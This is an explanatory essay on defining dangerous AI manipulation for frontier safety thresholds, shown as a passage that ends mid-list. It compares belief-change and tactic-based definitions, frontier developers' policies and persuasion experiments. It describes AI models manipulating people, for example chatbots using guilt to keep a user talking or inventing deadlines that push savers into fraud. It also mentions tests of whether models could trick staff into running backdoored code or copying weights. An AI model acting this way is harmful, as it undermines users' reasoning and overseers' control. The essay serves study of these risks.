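# Defining dangerous AI manipulation: by how far beliefs move or by the tactics used

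## What a threshold for AI manipulation has to define

AI manipulation is influence that an AI system exerts on a person's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or weakening that person's capacity to reason. Most of the systems in question are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can hold long conversations and adjust to each reply. A fraudster, a political campaign or a government could use a model to mislead people on a large scale, and a model could also use manipulative tactics without anyone asking it to. Many developers and regulators accept that this ability could become dangerous, but they have not agreed on how to tell when it has. This matters in practice because some developers have begun to attach commitments to that threshold.

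### What a capability threshold is for

Since September 2023, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models have been publishing safety policies that say which abilities would worry them and what they would do in response. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer adds protection. An advantage of setting thresholds in advance is that the company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

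Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, called critical capability levels (CCLs), by working backwards from harm. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each CCL as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. It tests each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Slightly below each CCL, it sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually means new safeguards, but the company may simply move the alert threshold if the model still looks far from the CCL and the risk acceptable.

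Crossing a CCL for misuse has heavier consequences. The company then protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against theft. For manipulation it recommends security level 2+, which it designed to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but it may use a lower level if it judges that adequate. Before a general release, it must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it. The company can keep developing the model and using it internally without waiting for that approval.

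Google DeepMind has had such a level for harmful manipulation since September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced it. Google still assesses new models against it, most recently in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Few other developers have set one. Of the nine policies with thresholds in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind's listed manipulation as a danger it covered. NVIDIA's policy also named it but had no capability thresholds.

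Part of the reason may be that it is hard to set a threshold for manipulation. Hardly anyone has an innocent need for help releasing a nerve agent, but people often pay to be persuaded. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) points to the demand for persuasive techniques in educational coaching and weight management. If the company sets the threshold too low, it will treat a good AI tutor as dangerous. If it sets the threshold too high, or on the wrong quantity, it will apply only ordinary safeguards to a model that could help swindle thousands of people.

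Regulation also constrains the definition. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR reproduces, commits signatories to measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do. Signatories may add other quantities, including a model's tendencies. So a usable definition of dangerous manipulation has to name something a developer can test, preferably before release.

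### Persuasion and its neighbours

The vocabulary comes mostly from philosophy and psychology, and researchers at Google DeepMind have adapted it to AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. By this definition, a woman who talks her brother into giving up smoking has persuaded him, whatever tactics she used.

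*Rational persuasion* is persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that the person can weigh. The sister shows her brother the figures on lung disease, he thinks them over, and they convince him. He could have rejected the figures if they had been poor. This possibility is essential because, in Akbulut and colleagues' account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

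*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The sister now uses guilt instead of evidence when she tells her brother that a man who loved his children would have stopped years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists the guilt trip among ten everyday examples, along with peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement).

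On this account, *deception*, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation, as when the sister lies to her brother that the clinic has rung about a shadow on his scan. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some manipulation involves no deception, since playing on someone's emotions need not give them a false belief.

*Coercion* falls outside persuasion in this scheme, because it removes options instead of changing how the person sees them. For example, the sister tells her brother, who shares her flat, that she will put him out on the street tonight unless he stops. *Coercive Wage Offers* summarises the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, in which coercion works through a threat. Unlike an offer, a threat would leave the person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events.

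These borders are less firm than the definitions suggest. A friend who threatens to sulk is making a kind of threat, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this in its list of manipulative tactics. Most real conversations also mix different kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, though important in theory, "is hard to sustain in practice". A threshold based on that line has to work on transcripts that contain both kinds of influence, sometimes within one sentence.

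### Process harm and outcome harm

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains the concern with two scenarios. In one, a model gives a person facts that lead to a well-informed healthcare decision and better health. In the other, a model uses fear to push a person into an ill-informed decision that damages their health. The scenarios differ in both the means and the result, but facts can also lead to worse health, and fear to better health.

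El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong a manipulative attempt does to a person's reasoning. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows when an attempt succeeds and the new belief or act is bad for someone. The brother whose sister lied about his scan has suffered process harm, even though the lie may help him live ten years longer. In their example of the opposite case, someone uses good reasons to persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child falls ill because neither of them knew the child was allergic to an ingredient.

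On this view, any attempt at manipulation causes process harm, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting change is harmful. The same change can help one person and harm another. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that a model that persuades its users to count calories may help one reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

Akbulut and colleagues use a measurable proxy for each kind of harm. For process harm, they use *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues under given instructions. A cue is a recognisable tactic in a reply, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. For outcome harm, they use *efficacy*, which is how often or how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model, relative to a comparison group. If people who discuss a policy with a model move 12 points on a 100-point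 scale of agreement, while people who only read about it move 7, efficacy is 5 points.

Belief change is an imperfect stand-in for both manipulation and harm. Akbulut and colleagues speak of "persuasive" efficacy because the honest parts of a conversation may do as much to change someone's mind as the manipulative parts. A 5-point shift on a scale may or may not be harmful. Researchers cannot test by experiment whether a model can ruin or injure people, because doing that to participants would be unethical.

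### Three definitions in notation

Let D stand for the change in belief or behaviour that a model brings about, measured against a comparison group. Let T stand for the model's use of a tactic from some agreed list of manipulative ones, and H for severe harm. An arrow means "causes". The three ways of defining a dangerous model are then:

- **Belief-change definition:** the model is dangerous if D > d, where d is a size fixed in advance.
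- **Mechanism-based definition:** the model is dangerous if T is present or, in a more lenient version, if T occurs more often than some fixed rate t.
- **Combined definition:** the model is dangerous if T → D → H.

The arrows make the combined definition harder to meet. If a sales chatbot flatters a customer, who then buys a bad pension and loses a great deal of money, T, D and H have all occurred. But if the customer ignored the flattery and bought because of the advertised price, the first arrow is missing and the definition does not apply.

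The table applies the definitions to four invented chatbots that advise people on their savings. It assumes that in each case where savers move their money, enough of them do so for D to exceed d.

| What the chatbot does | Belief-change | Mechanism-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains fees accurately; savers switch to a cheaper fund and gain | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |
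| Tries to shame savers into switching; nobody moves | Not dangerous | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| Invents a deadline; savers rush into a fraudulent fund and lose everything | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Gives accurate but incomplete facts; savers switch and lose everything | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

All three give the same result for the invented deadline, the kind of case people usually mean by AI manipulation, but they differ on other cases. A developer who relies on D alone will flag the chatbot that saved people money. Requiring T means missing the chatbot that ruined people by giving them incomplete facts.

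The definitions are easy to mix up. When Google DeepMind's level appeared, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described it as a new category for "persuasiveness", covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. That is close to a definition based on how far beliefs move. The article then quoted the company's own phrase, "powerful manipulative capabilities", which appears to include tactics as well.

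D, T and H each require further choices, too. For D, someone has to decide whether to count changes in opinions or in actions, and how long a change must last. T needs a list of tactics, and the model features that El-Sayed and colleagues connect with persuasion range from politeness to gaslighting, so someone has to decide which of them are manipulative. H needs a scale of harm with a cutoff for "severe", and a way to estimate harm without causing it.

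### What was done, and what a model could do

So far the notation could describe either a manipulative *act*, meaning what a person or system did to a particular person, or a *capability*, meaning what a model could do in someone's hands. El-Sayed and colleagues define the act. Their definition covers manipulative outputs, which are pieces of text that a system generates and communicates to a user, and one can apply it to a single message. A threshold in a safety policy concerns capability. Google DeepMind describes misuse as the danger that "threat actors" will use the critical capabilities of a released or stolen model to cause harm, and OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, likewise frames thresholds around what a system might help someone do or might do alone.

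Whether a model has manipulated anyone can be a poor guide to how well it could. A model that tells one lonely user she would be heartless to log off has manipulated her, but it may be far too clumsy to endanger the public. Another model may be able to manipulate people very well but never have done so, because its developer trained it to refuse. The second model is more worrying when it comes to setting a threshold. Google DeepMind guards model weights because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. The model's trained reluctance to manipulate would then no longer protect people.

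To test capability, a developer has to tell the model to manipulate and see how well it does. Akbulut and colleagues do this in a condition they call explicit steering, in which the model receives a hidden goal and orders to use particular manipulative cues. King describes these explicit instructions as a simulation of misuse. In the other condition, the model receives only the hidden goal, so its behavior is better evidence of its own tendencies.

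A capability threshold replaces D with D(u), the change in belief that the model produces under instructions u, and uses the largest D(u) that a determined misuser could plausibly obtain. The belief-change definition needs little adjustment to work this way. The mechanism-based definition works less well in its simplest form, which counts any model that could use T. Any model that writes fluent dialogue can presumably write a guilt trip on request, so nearly every current model would meet the threshold. Defenders of the mechanism-based definition therefore need to add a criterion, either how often the model uses T without being asked or how skilfully it does so.

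The hard part of the combined definition is H, the harm. A court can examine what happened to the victim, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to forecast the harm. Google DeepMind counts only harm beyond a baseline without generative AI, so the developer must also estimate how many of the same people human fraudsters and propagandists would have reached anyway.

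## The case for defining danger by how far beliefs move

The belief-change definition requires a developer to measure only the change in belief or behaviour. A developer can do this with ordinary survey methods, even if it cannot forecast harm or get its staff to agree on which tactics are manipulative. OpenAI graded its models this way from December 2023 to April 2025, and some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion since then have measured the same thing.

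### Why effects might be enough

People lose money, health or votes because of what they come to believe and do. Suppose a chatbot persuades two savers to put equal pensions into a fraudulent fund, one by frightening her and the other by showing him a plausible chart. They lose the same amount. A third saver sees through the chatbot and keeps her pension. She has suffered process harm, the harm of being subjected to manipulation, but that alone seems unlikely to reach the severity that frontier safety policies address.

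Defining danger by how far beliefs move is useful for screening, because severe harm from persuasion nearly always requires someone to change their mind or behaviour. If testers try hard to make a model persuasive and it still changes nobody's mind or behaviour, it is unlikely to cause severe harm through persuasion, whatever tactics it uses. Passing a test for tactics is less reassuring, because a model could avoid every tactic on the list and still be very persuasive.

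Measuring how far beliefs move also requires no theory of manipulation. Careful readers can disagree about whether a chatbot's remark was a guilt trip or a fair reminder, but not about whether average agreement with a policy rose from 45 to 59 on a 100-point scale.

This definition also doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the model will persuade. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several advantages an AI system might have over a human persuader. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, it never tires, and it can adjust its messages using what it has learned from other people. None of these would show up as a manipulative cue in a transcript, but each would raise D if it worked.

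Finally, researchers can give human persuaders the same test. Comparing a model with salespeople or campaigners on one scale helps establish the baseline against which Google DeepMind assesses harm.

The drawback of ignoring means and ends is that a model scores as high for talking people out of a conspiracy theory as for talking them into one.

### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The persuasion category covered the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them. In its report on the framework, The Decoder cited an earlier prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence.

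OpenAI graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whether in one-to-one conversations or in a highly polished podcast. Once a model can match a given level of persuasion, anyone with access can produce as much of it as they want at almost no cost.

| Level | Persuasive effect | OpenAI's reason | What OpenAI committed to |
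|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to reading a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | No restriction |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or to a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams | No restriction |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No release until safeguards bring the model down to medium; stronger security against theft |
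| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development until safeguards bring the model down to high |

The definitions name no tactics, but OpenAI did place its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion. Its list of possible tests had the letter X where the results would go. One would compare whether a model or a person, acting as a digital "friend" in a long-running chat, changed people's political beliefs more. Others would count actions, such as giving to charity, installing a browser extension or entering login details on a phishing site. Two would test whether a model could get OpenAI's own employees to run code with a hidden backdoor or try to copy the company's model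 weights.

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. For the first rating, testers made the most dangerous version of the model they could, using tailored prompts and extra training for the misuse in question. The second rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence, the company's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative" and expected to revise them.

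OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) records that by April 2025 the company had published findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI followed its rule, it had judged the persuasive ability of all six to be medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The framework reserves the closest tracking for abilities whose risks meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must also be tests that closely track the potential for that harm, and a scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have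 caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or beyond remedy.

OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm without going through the criteria one by one. A model that swung a national election might cause no deaths and no damage that anyone could put a dollar value on. Persuasion also fits poorly with the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. OpenAI's objection seems to have been to the link between D and H, as it did not claim that its models were unpersuasive.

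But the threshold for harm had barely changed. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and it still included persuasion because of its possible effects on elections and democracy. So the decision to remove persuasion depended largely on whether damage to politics counts as severe harm, and measuring belief change can't settle that question.

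OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Part of the old category is still in the new framework, which includes successful social engineering attacks under a research category called long-range autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion.

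OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels for every category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported this among the first revisions since 2023. The company said these levels had played no operational role in its work.

OpenAI's 2026 changes have not restored persuasion as a tracked category. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the announcement came after a model called Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed in September that the model had reached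 that threshold, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In October, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI had reorganised its Model Spec around five values, among them honesty and human agency. Those values describe how a model should behave, so they set no limit on how far it may move people's beliefs.

### How to measure a change of belief

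Suppose researchers want to know how far a model can shift people's views on a tax on sugary drinks. They recruit 400 people and ask each to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign 200 to talk with a model that argues for the tax and 200 to talk with a model about something unrelated, such as gardening. Afterward, everyone rates the tax again.

Say both groups start at an average of 45, and afterwards the first group averages 59 and the second 47. The first group has risen by 14 points, but the model cannot take credit for all of it. The gardening group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the first question made people think about the tax. So:

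D = (59 − 45) − (47 − 45) = 12 points

The researchers can attribute the 12 points to the conversation because they assigned people to conversations at random. If people had chosen their own, those already warming to the tax might have picked the one about tax. Asking for a rating beforehand makes the estimate more precise, because the researchers can compare people who started with the same rating.

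What D measures depends on the comparison group. If that group chatted about gardening, D measures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. If they read a leaflet about the tax, D measures only what talking to the model adds to reading the leaflet. If they talked to a human campaigner, D measures how much more persuasive the model was than the campaigner, which could be zero even if both were very persuasive.

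People who find the model irritating may leave before the second rating, which would make the model look more persuasive than it is. Researchers check how many people left each group and recalculate the effect using pessimistic assumptions about those who did. The change in belief may also fade, so researchers ask the same people for another rating weeks or months later. If the 12-point change has shrunk to 3 points, a quarter of the effect remains.

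### What an odds ratio leaves out

Some outcomes are not a matter of degree. A person either signs the petition or does not, and researchers often report such results as an odds ratio. Suppose 30 of 100 people change sides after talking to a model, and 15 of 100 do so in the comparison group. The odds of changing sides are the number who did divided by the number who did not:

- With the model: 30 / 70 = 0.429
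- In the comparison group: 15 / 85 = 0.176
- Odds ratio: 0.429 / 0.176 = 2.43

The model has moved an extra 15 people in every 100. If the same odds ratio, 2.43, applied to something that only 1 person in 100 would do anyway, the odds would rise from 1/99, or 0.0101, to 0.0245, which corresponds to 2.4 people in 100. The model would have moved about 1.4 extra people in every 100.

| People in 100 who change anyway | People in 100 who change with the model | Extra people moved |
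|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| 90 | 95.6 | 5.6 |

Every row has an odds ratio of 2.43. The odds ratio alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a model changes beliefs "substantially" under a safety policy, and a developer that reports one should also give the base rate.

The top row could still involve serious harm. The most damaging acts, such as sending one's savings to a stranger, are mostly things few people would do unprompted. An extra 1.4 people in 100 who send their savings to a fraudster may matter far more than an extra 20 who change their minds about a sugar tax, so someone still has to decide how bad each outcome is.

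### Models against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how current models compare with skilled human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments on British issues and causes, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a policy position before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

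The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, the strategy an earlier experiment had found most effective. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for time spent researching them. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

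| Persuader | Number of people | Shift against the comparison group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they were still 4.1 points behind the AI, compared with 6.0 points before coaching. The 6.0 figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI results from the same study. No individual human estimate was higher than the AI average.

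Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The odds ratios are between about 1.8 and 2.9 in the AI's favour. These ratios compare the AI with human persuaders, so comparing it with a neutral chat would give a different ratio.

A fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they had a neutral chat or talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

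Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to find out what gave the AI its lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

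Supporters of the belief-change definition can point to this result, because a list of manipulative tactics would probably not include writing long replies quickly. Persuasion by a flood of claims may or may not be dangerous when the claims are true, but measuring D at least detects it.

The results also show that, in text conversations about policy, models already on sale have crossed a threshold set at the level of an expert human. A developer that had adopted this threshold, along with OpenAI's old rule against releasing a model above it, would now have to restrict ordinary chatbots or explain why the threshold was in the wrong place. Limiting the speed and length of replies might bring a model back under the threshold, but would be little use against someone who had stolen the model's weights.

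OpenAI's 2023 levels would have worked no better. The models clearly beat the benchmark for medium, a randomly chosen person. They were far from critical, since about half of the opponents they talked to were still unconvinced, and no one in these experiments was asked to act against their own interest. It is unclear whether they reached high, the level at which OpenAI would have had to hold a model back, because the benchmark was a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define. Researchers can hardly assign voters at random to a 14-minute conversation with a national leader, so they have no obvious way to test whether a model matches one.

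### Testing persuasion on other models

Experiments with thousands of paid volunteers are slow and expensive for a developer that releases a new model every few months. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has tried replacing the volunteers with another model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the risk as a model causing significant shifts in the opinions of people or other models through dialogue, "especially when changes are achieved via unfair cognitive influence". Under this description, the shift in opinion is central, and unfair means make the risk worse.

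In the version they published in February 2026, Liu and colleagues use ten newly released language models to test how well one model persuades another, scored by how far the opinion shifts. They report that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are significantly more capable persuaders than earlier generations. They developed a training method that cut opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36% without reducing the models' general abilities. They present it as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that it makes models harder to persuade.

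Testing on models lets a developer run thousands of conversations overnight and simulate ruinous choices that no ethics board would allow with people. The results also matter in themselves if one AI system may try to talk another into something. But they are weak evidence about people until someone shows that whatever moves a model also moves a person. A model has no savings to lose and no friends to consult, and its "opinion" may shift because its developer trained it to agree with users. The 62.36% figure, like an odds ratio, is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a cut of that size could be large or trivial depending on the score before training.

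### Weaknesses of the measure

Participants in an experiment may report what they think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just heard fifteen minutes of arguments for a policy can guess why they are being asked to rate it again. People who chatted about a neutral topic get no such hint, so comparing the two groups does not remove the problem. It matters less when comparing AI with human persuaders, since both sets of participants can make the same guess.

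Hackenburg and colleagues have a partial answer. In September 2026 they contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect was still detectable, and the researchers argue that inattentive or obliging answers would not last that long. The argument is good, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. Among these people the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and nobody can say how much of the lost 11 points was real belief that later faded and how much was never belief. The donation experiment offers some independent support, because giving away money is a bigger commitment than moving a slider, though an obliging participant might also give a few pence.

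The same decay creates a problem for the threshold. If a developer sets d at 5 points, these models count as dangerous on the day of the conversation and safe the following year. A fraud needs the change to last only until the victim sends the money, which can be the same day, whereas swaying an election requires a change that lasts until polling day. The right moment to measure therefore depends on the harm the developer has in mind, although the definition was supposed to work without a theory of harm. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effects on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. Nobody has tested in this setting whether repeated conversations would sustain the change or add to it, which could matter a great deal for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

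The stakes were also low, since participants were discussing policies on which most of them would never have to act, or deciding what to do with at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, so a 13-point shift in opinion is a poor guide to what people would do with their pensions. People may guard their savings more carefully than their views on policy, or they may be easier to persuade when they are frightened or lonely. The participants had volunteered, and their persuaders were strangers, to whom few people would give 14 minutes of attention in ordinary life.

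The hardest problem is the value of d. Comparison with humans seems to offer a natural line, but the human results ranged from 4.7 points to 9.7 depending on whom the researchers recruited and how they prepared them. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might have done better still. And whichever group a developer picks, there is no particular reason why danger should begin where a model overtakes it. OpenAI's own argument from cost implies that a model no better than an average person could be dangerous if it talked to millions of people for almost nothing. In rough terms:

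people moved = people reached × extra share who change

A model that moves an extra 15 people in 100 but reaches only 10,000 moves an extra 1,500 people in total, while one that moves an extra 1.4 in 100 but reaches ten million moves an extra 140,000. The experiment measures only how persuasive a model is to the people it reaches, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to persuasive content usually varies much more than its persuasiveness.

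A supporter of the definition could reply that many useful limits are partly arbitrary. The risk of a crash doesn't jump at the legal limit for blood alcohol, but governments can set that limit using data on how the risk rises with each drink. The equivalent for persuasion would be a curve that relates the shift in beliefs during a short experiment to the money people lose or the votes they change outside it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the net effect of a conversation on society to future research, which would first have to establish how often AI persuasion replaces persuasion people would have met anyway.

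## The case for defining danger by tactics

The mechanism-based definition does not need such a curve. It concerns how a model influences people, so a developer who adopts it need not know how many points of agreement correspond to a harm such as a lost pension. The developer does need to know which ways of influencing people are manipulative, and philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years without settling it. Testers who follow different accounts of manipulation will look for different things in the same conversation.

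### Five accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Two more specific accounts, manipulation as hidden influence and manipulation as careless influence, often come up in debates about technology.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice sends a cinema audience out to buy Coke, though such advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well. The definition fits guilt trips badly, because a man whose sister tells him that a loving father would have stopped smoking thinks about her remark, feels ashamed and decides what to do, deliberating throughout. Broadening the definition to any influence that is not rational would make it cover graphic pictures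 of what smoking does to the body, which are not obviously manipulative.

On the *trickery* account, a manipulator induces something faulty in the other person, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong thing, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. The standard example is Iago, who feeds Othello's jealousy until Othello kills his wife. The account does not easily cover a teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in, since the parent believes nothing false and knows exactly what is going on. Its defenders also disagree about whether the manipulator must think the belief is faulty or whether it only has to be faulty. A chatbot that repeats a common myth about pension fees would be manipulating on the second view, but on the first, someone would have to establish what the chatbot takes to be true.

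The *pressure* account easily counts nagging as manipulation. In its best-known example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep on good terms with her. But the account doesn't cover Iago's planting of the handkerchief that seems to prove an affair, because he puts no pressure on Othello. Most defenders of the account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so they can add trickery as the other, though that leaves open what the two have in common. Robert Noggle has proposed that both work by inducing mistakes, because a person who gives in to pressure acts against their better judgement.

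Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which exploits a person's weaknesses in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. They imagine a bank that works out who is financially desperate and shows those people advertisements for high-interest loans, without the customers knowing why they were chosen. Manipulation that happens openly is harder for this definition to explain. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who thinks New York too dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels the trip, though he hid nothing about his method. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do this are trying to hide their strategy and failing. That reply is less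 convincing for another case Klenk uses, in which a man keeps offering drinks to a recovering alcoholic who is competing with him for a promotion, and makes no secret of why.

Klenk himself defines manipulation as *careless influence*. The manipulator picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons to the other person. The man with the drinks cares only that his rival drinks. Klenk later renamed this the "indifference view" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. The account seems too broad, however. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview chooses it for its effect, and the suit reveals very little about how he works, but few people would call that manipulation.

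| Account | What a tester would have to establish | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | The reply worked without the person weighing anything | In the person's mind |
| Trickery | The reply encouraged a false belief or an emotion that did not suit the facts | In the transcript and the facts |
| Pressure | The reply attached a cost to refusing | In the transcript |
| Hidden influence | The person did not know how the model was influencing them | In what the person knew |
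| Careless influence | The model chose the method for its effect alone | In how the model produced the reply |

A developer who wants to score transcripts will find the trickery and pressure accounts easiest to use and the hidden-influence account hardest to turn into a threshold. Susser and colleagues say that, strictly, a manipulator has succeeded only when the target is unaware, so if the Trojans had seen through the wooden horse, the Greeks would only have attempted manipulation. Whether a chatbot manipulated someone would then depend on how observant that user was. Some AI researchers still use this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and describes an interface that shows users the tactics as they occur. Although the paper defines manipulation by the means used, it judges the interface by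 how far users' beliefs shift.

### What "deliberately" can mean for a model

Many of these accounts require the manipulator to act on purpose, a complicated requirement even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. She does not consciously mean to, but her behavior is plausibly manipulative. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form elaborate plans. The philosopher Marcia Baron therefore holds that it is enough for someone to aim to get their way and be reckless about how.

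For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate intent from incentive. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking. An incentive to manipulate exists if a route to the reward runs through the user's state of mind:

reply → user feels guilty about leaving → longer conversation → reward

The chatbot may never take this route, perhaps because its training was too short for it to learn that guilt works. Carroll and colleagues say that a system *intends* a behaviour if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. They want to separate a system that manipulates by chance from one that does so reliably. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI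 Act*, use the same idea to interpret "purposefully" in European law.

One of the tests that Carroll and colleagues review, by Hal Ashton, a co-author, has four conditions. Suppose the companion chatbot tells a user that she would be heartless to log off:

1. **It could have done something else.** It could have said goodnight.
2. **It can observe the result.** It can see whether she goes on typing.
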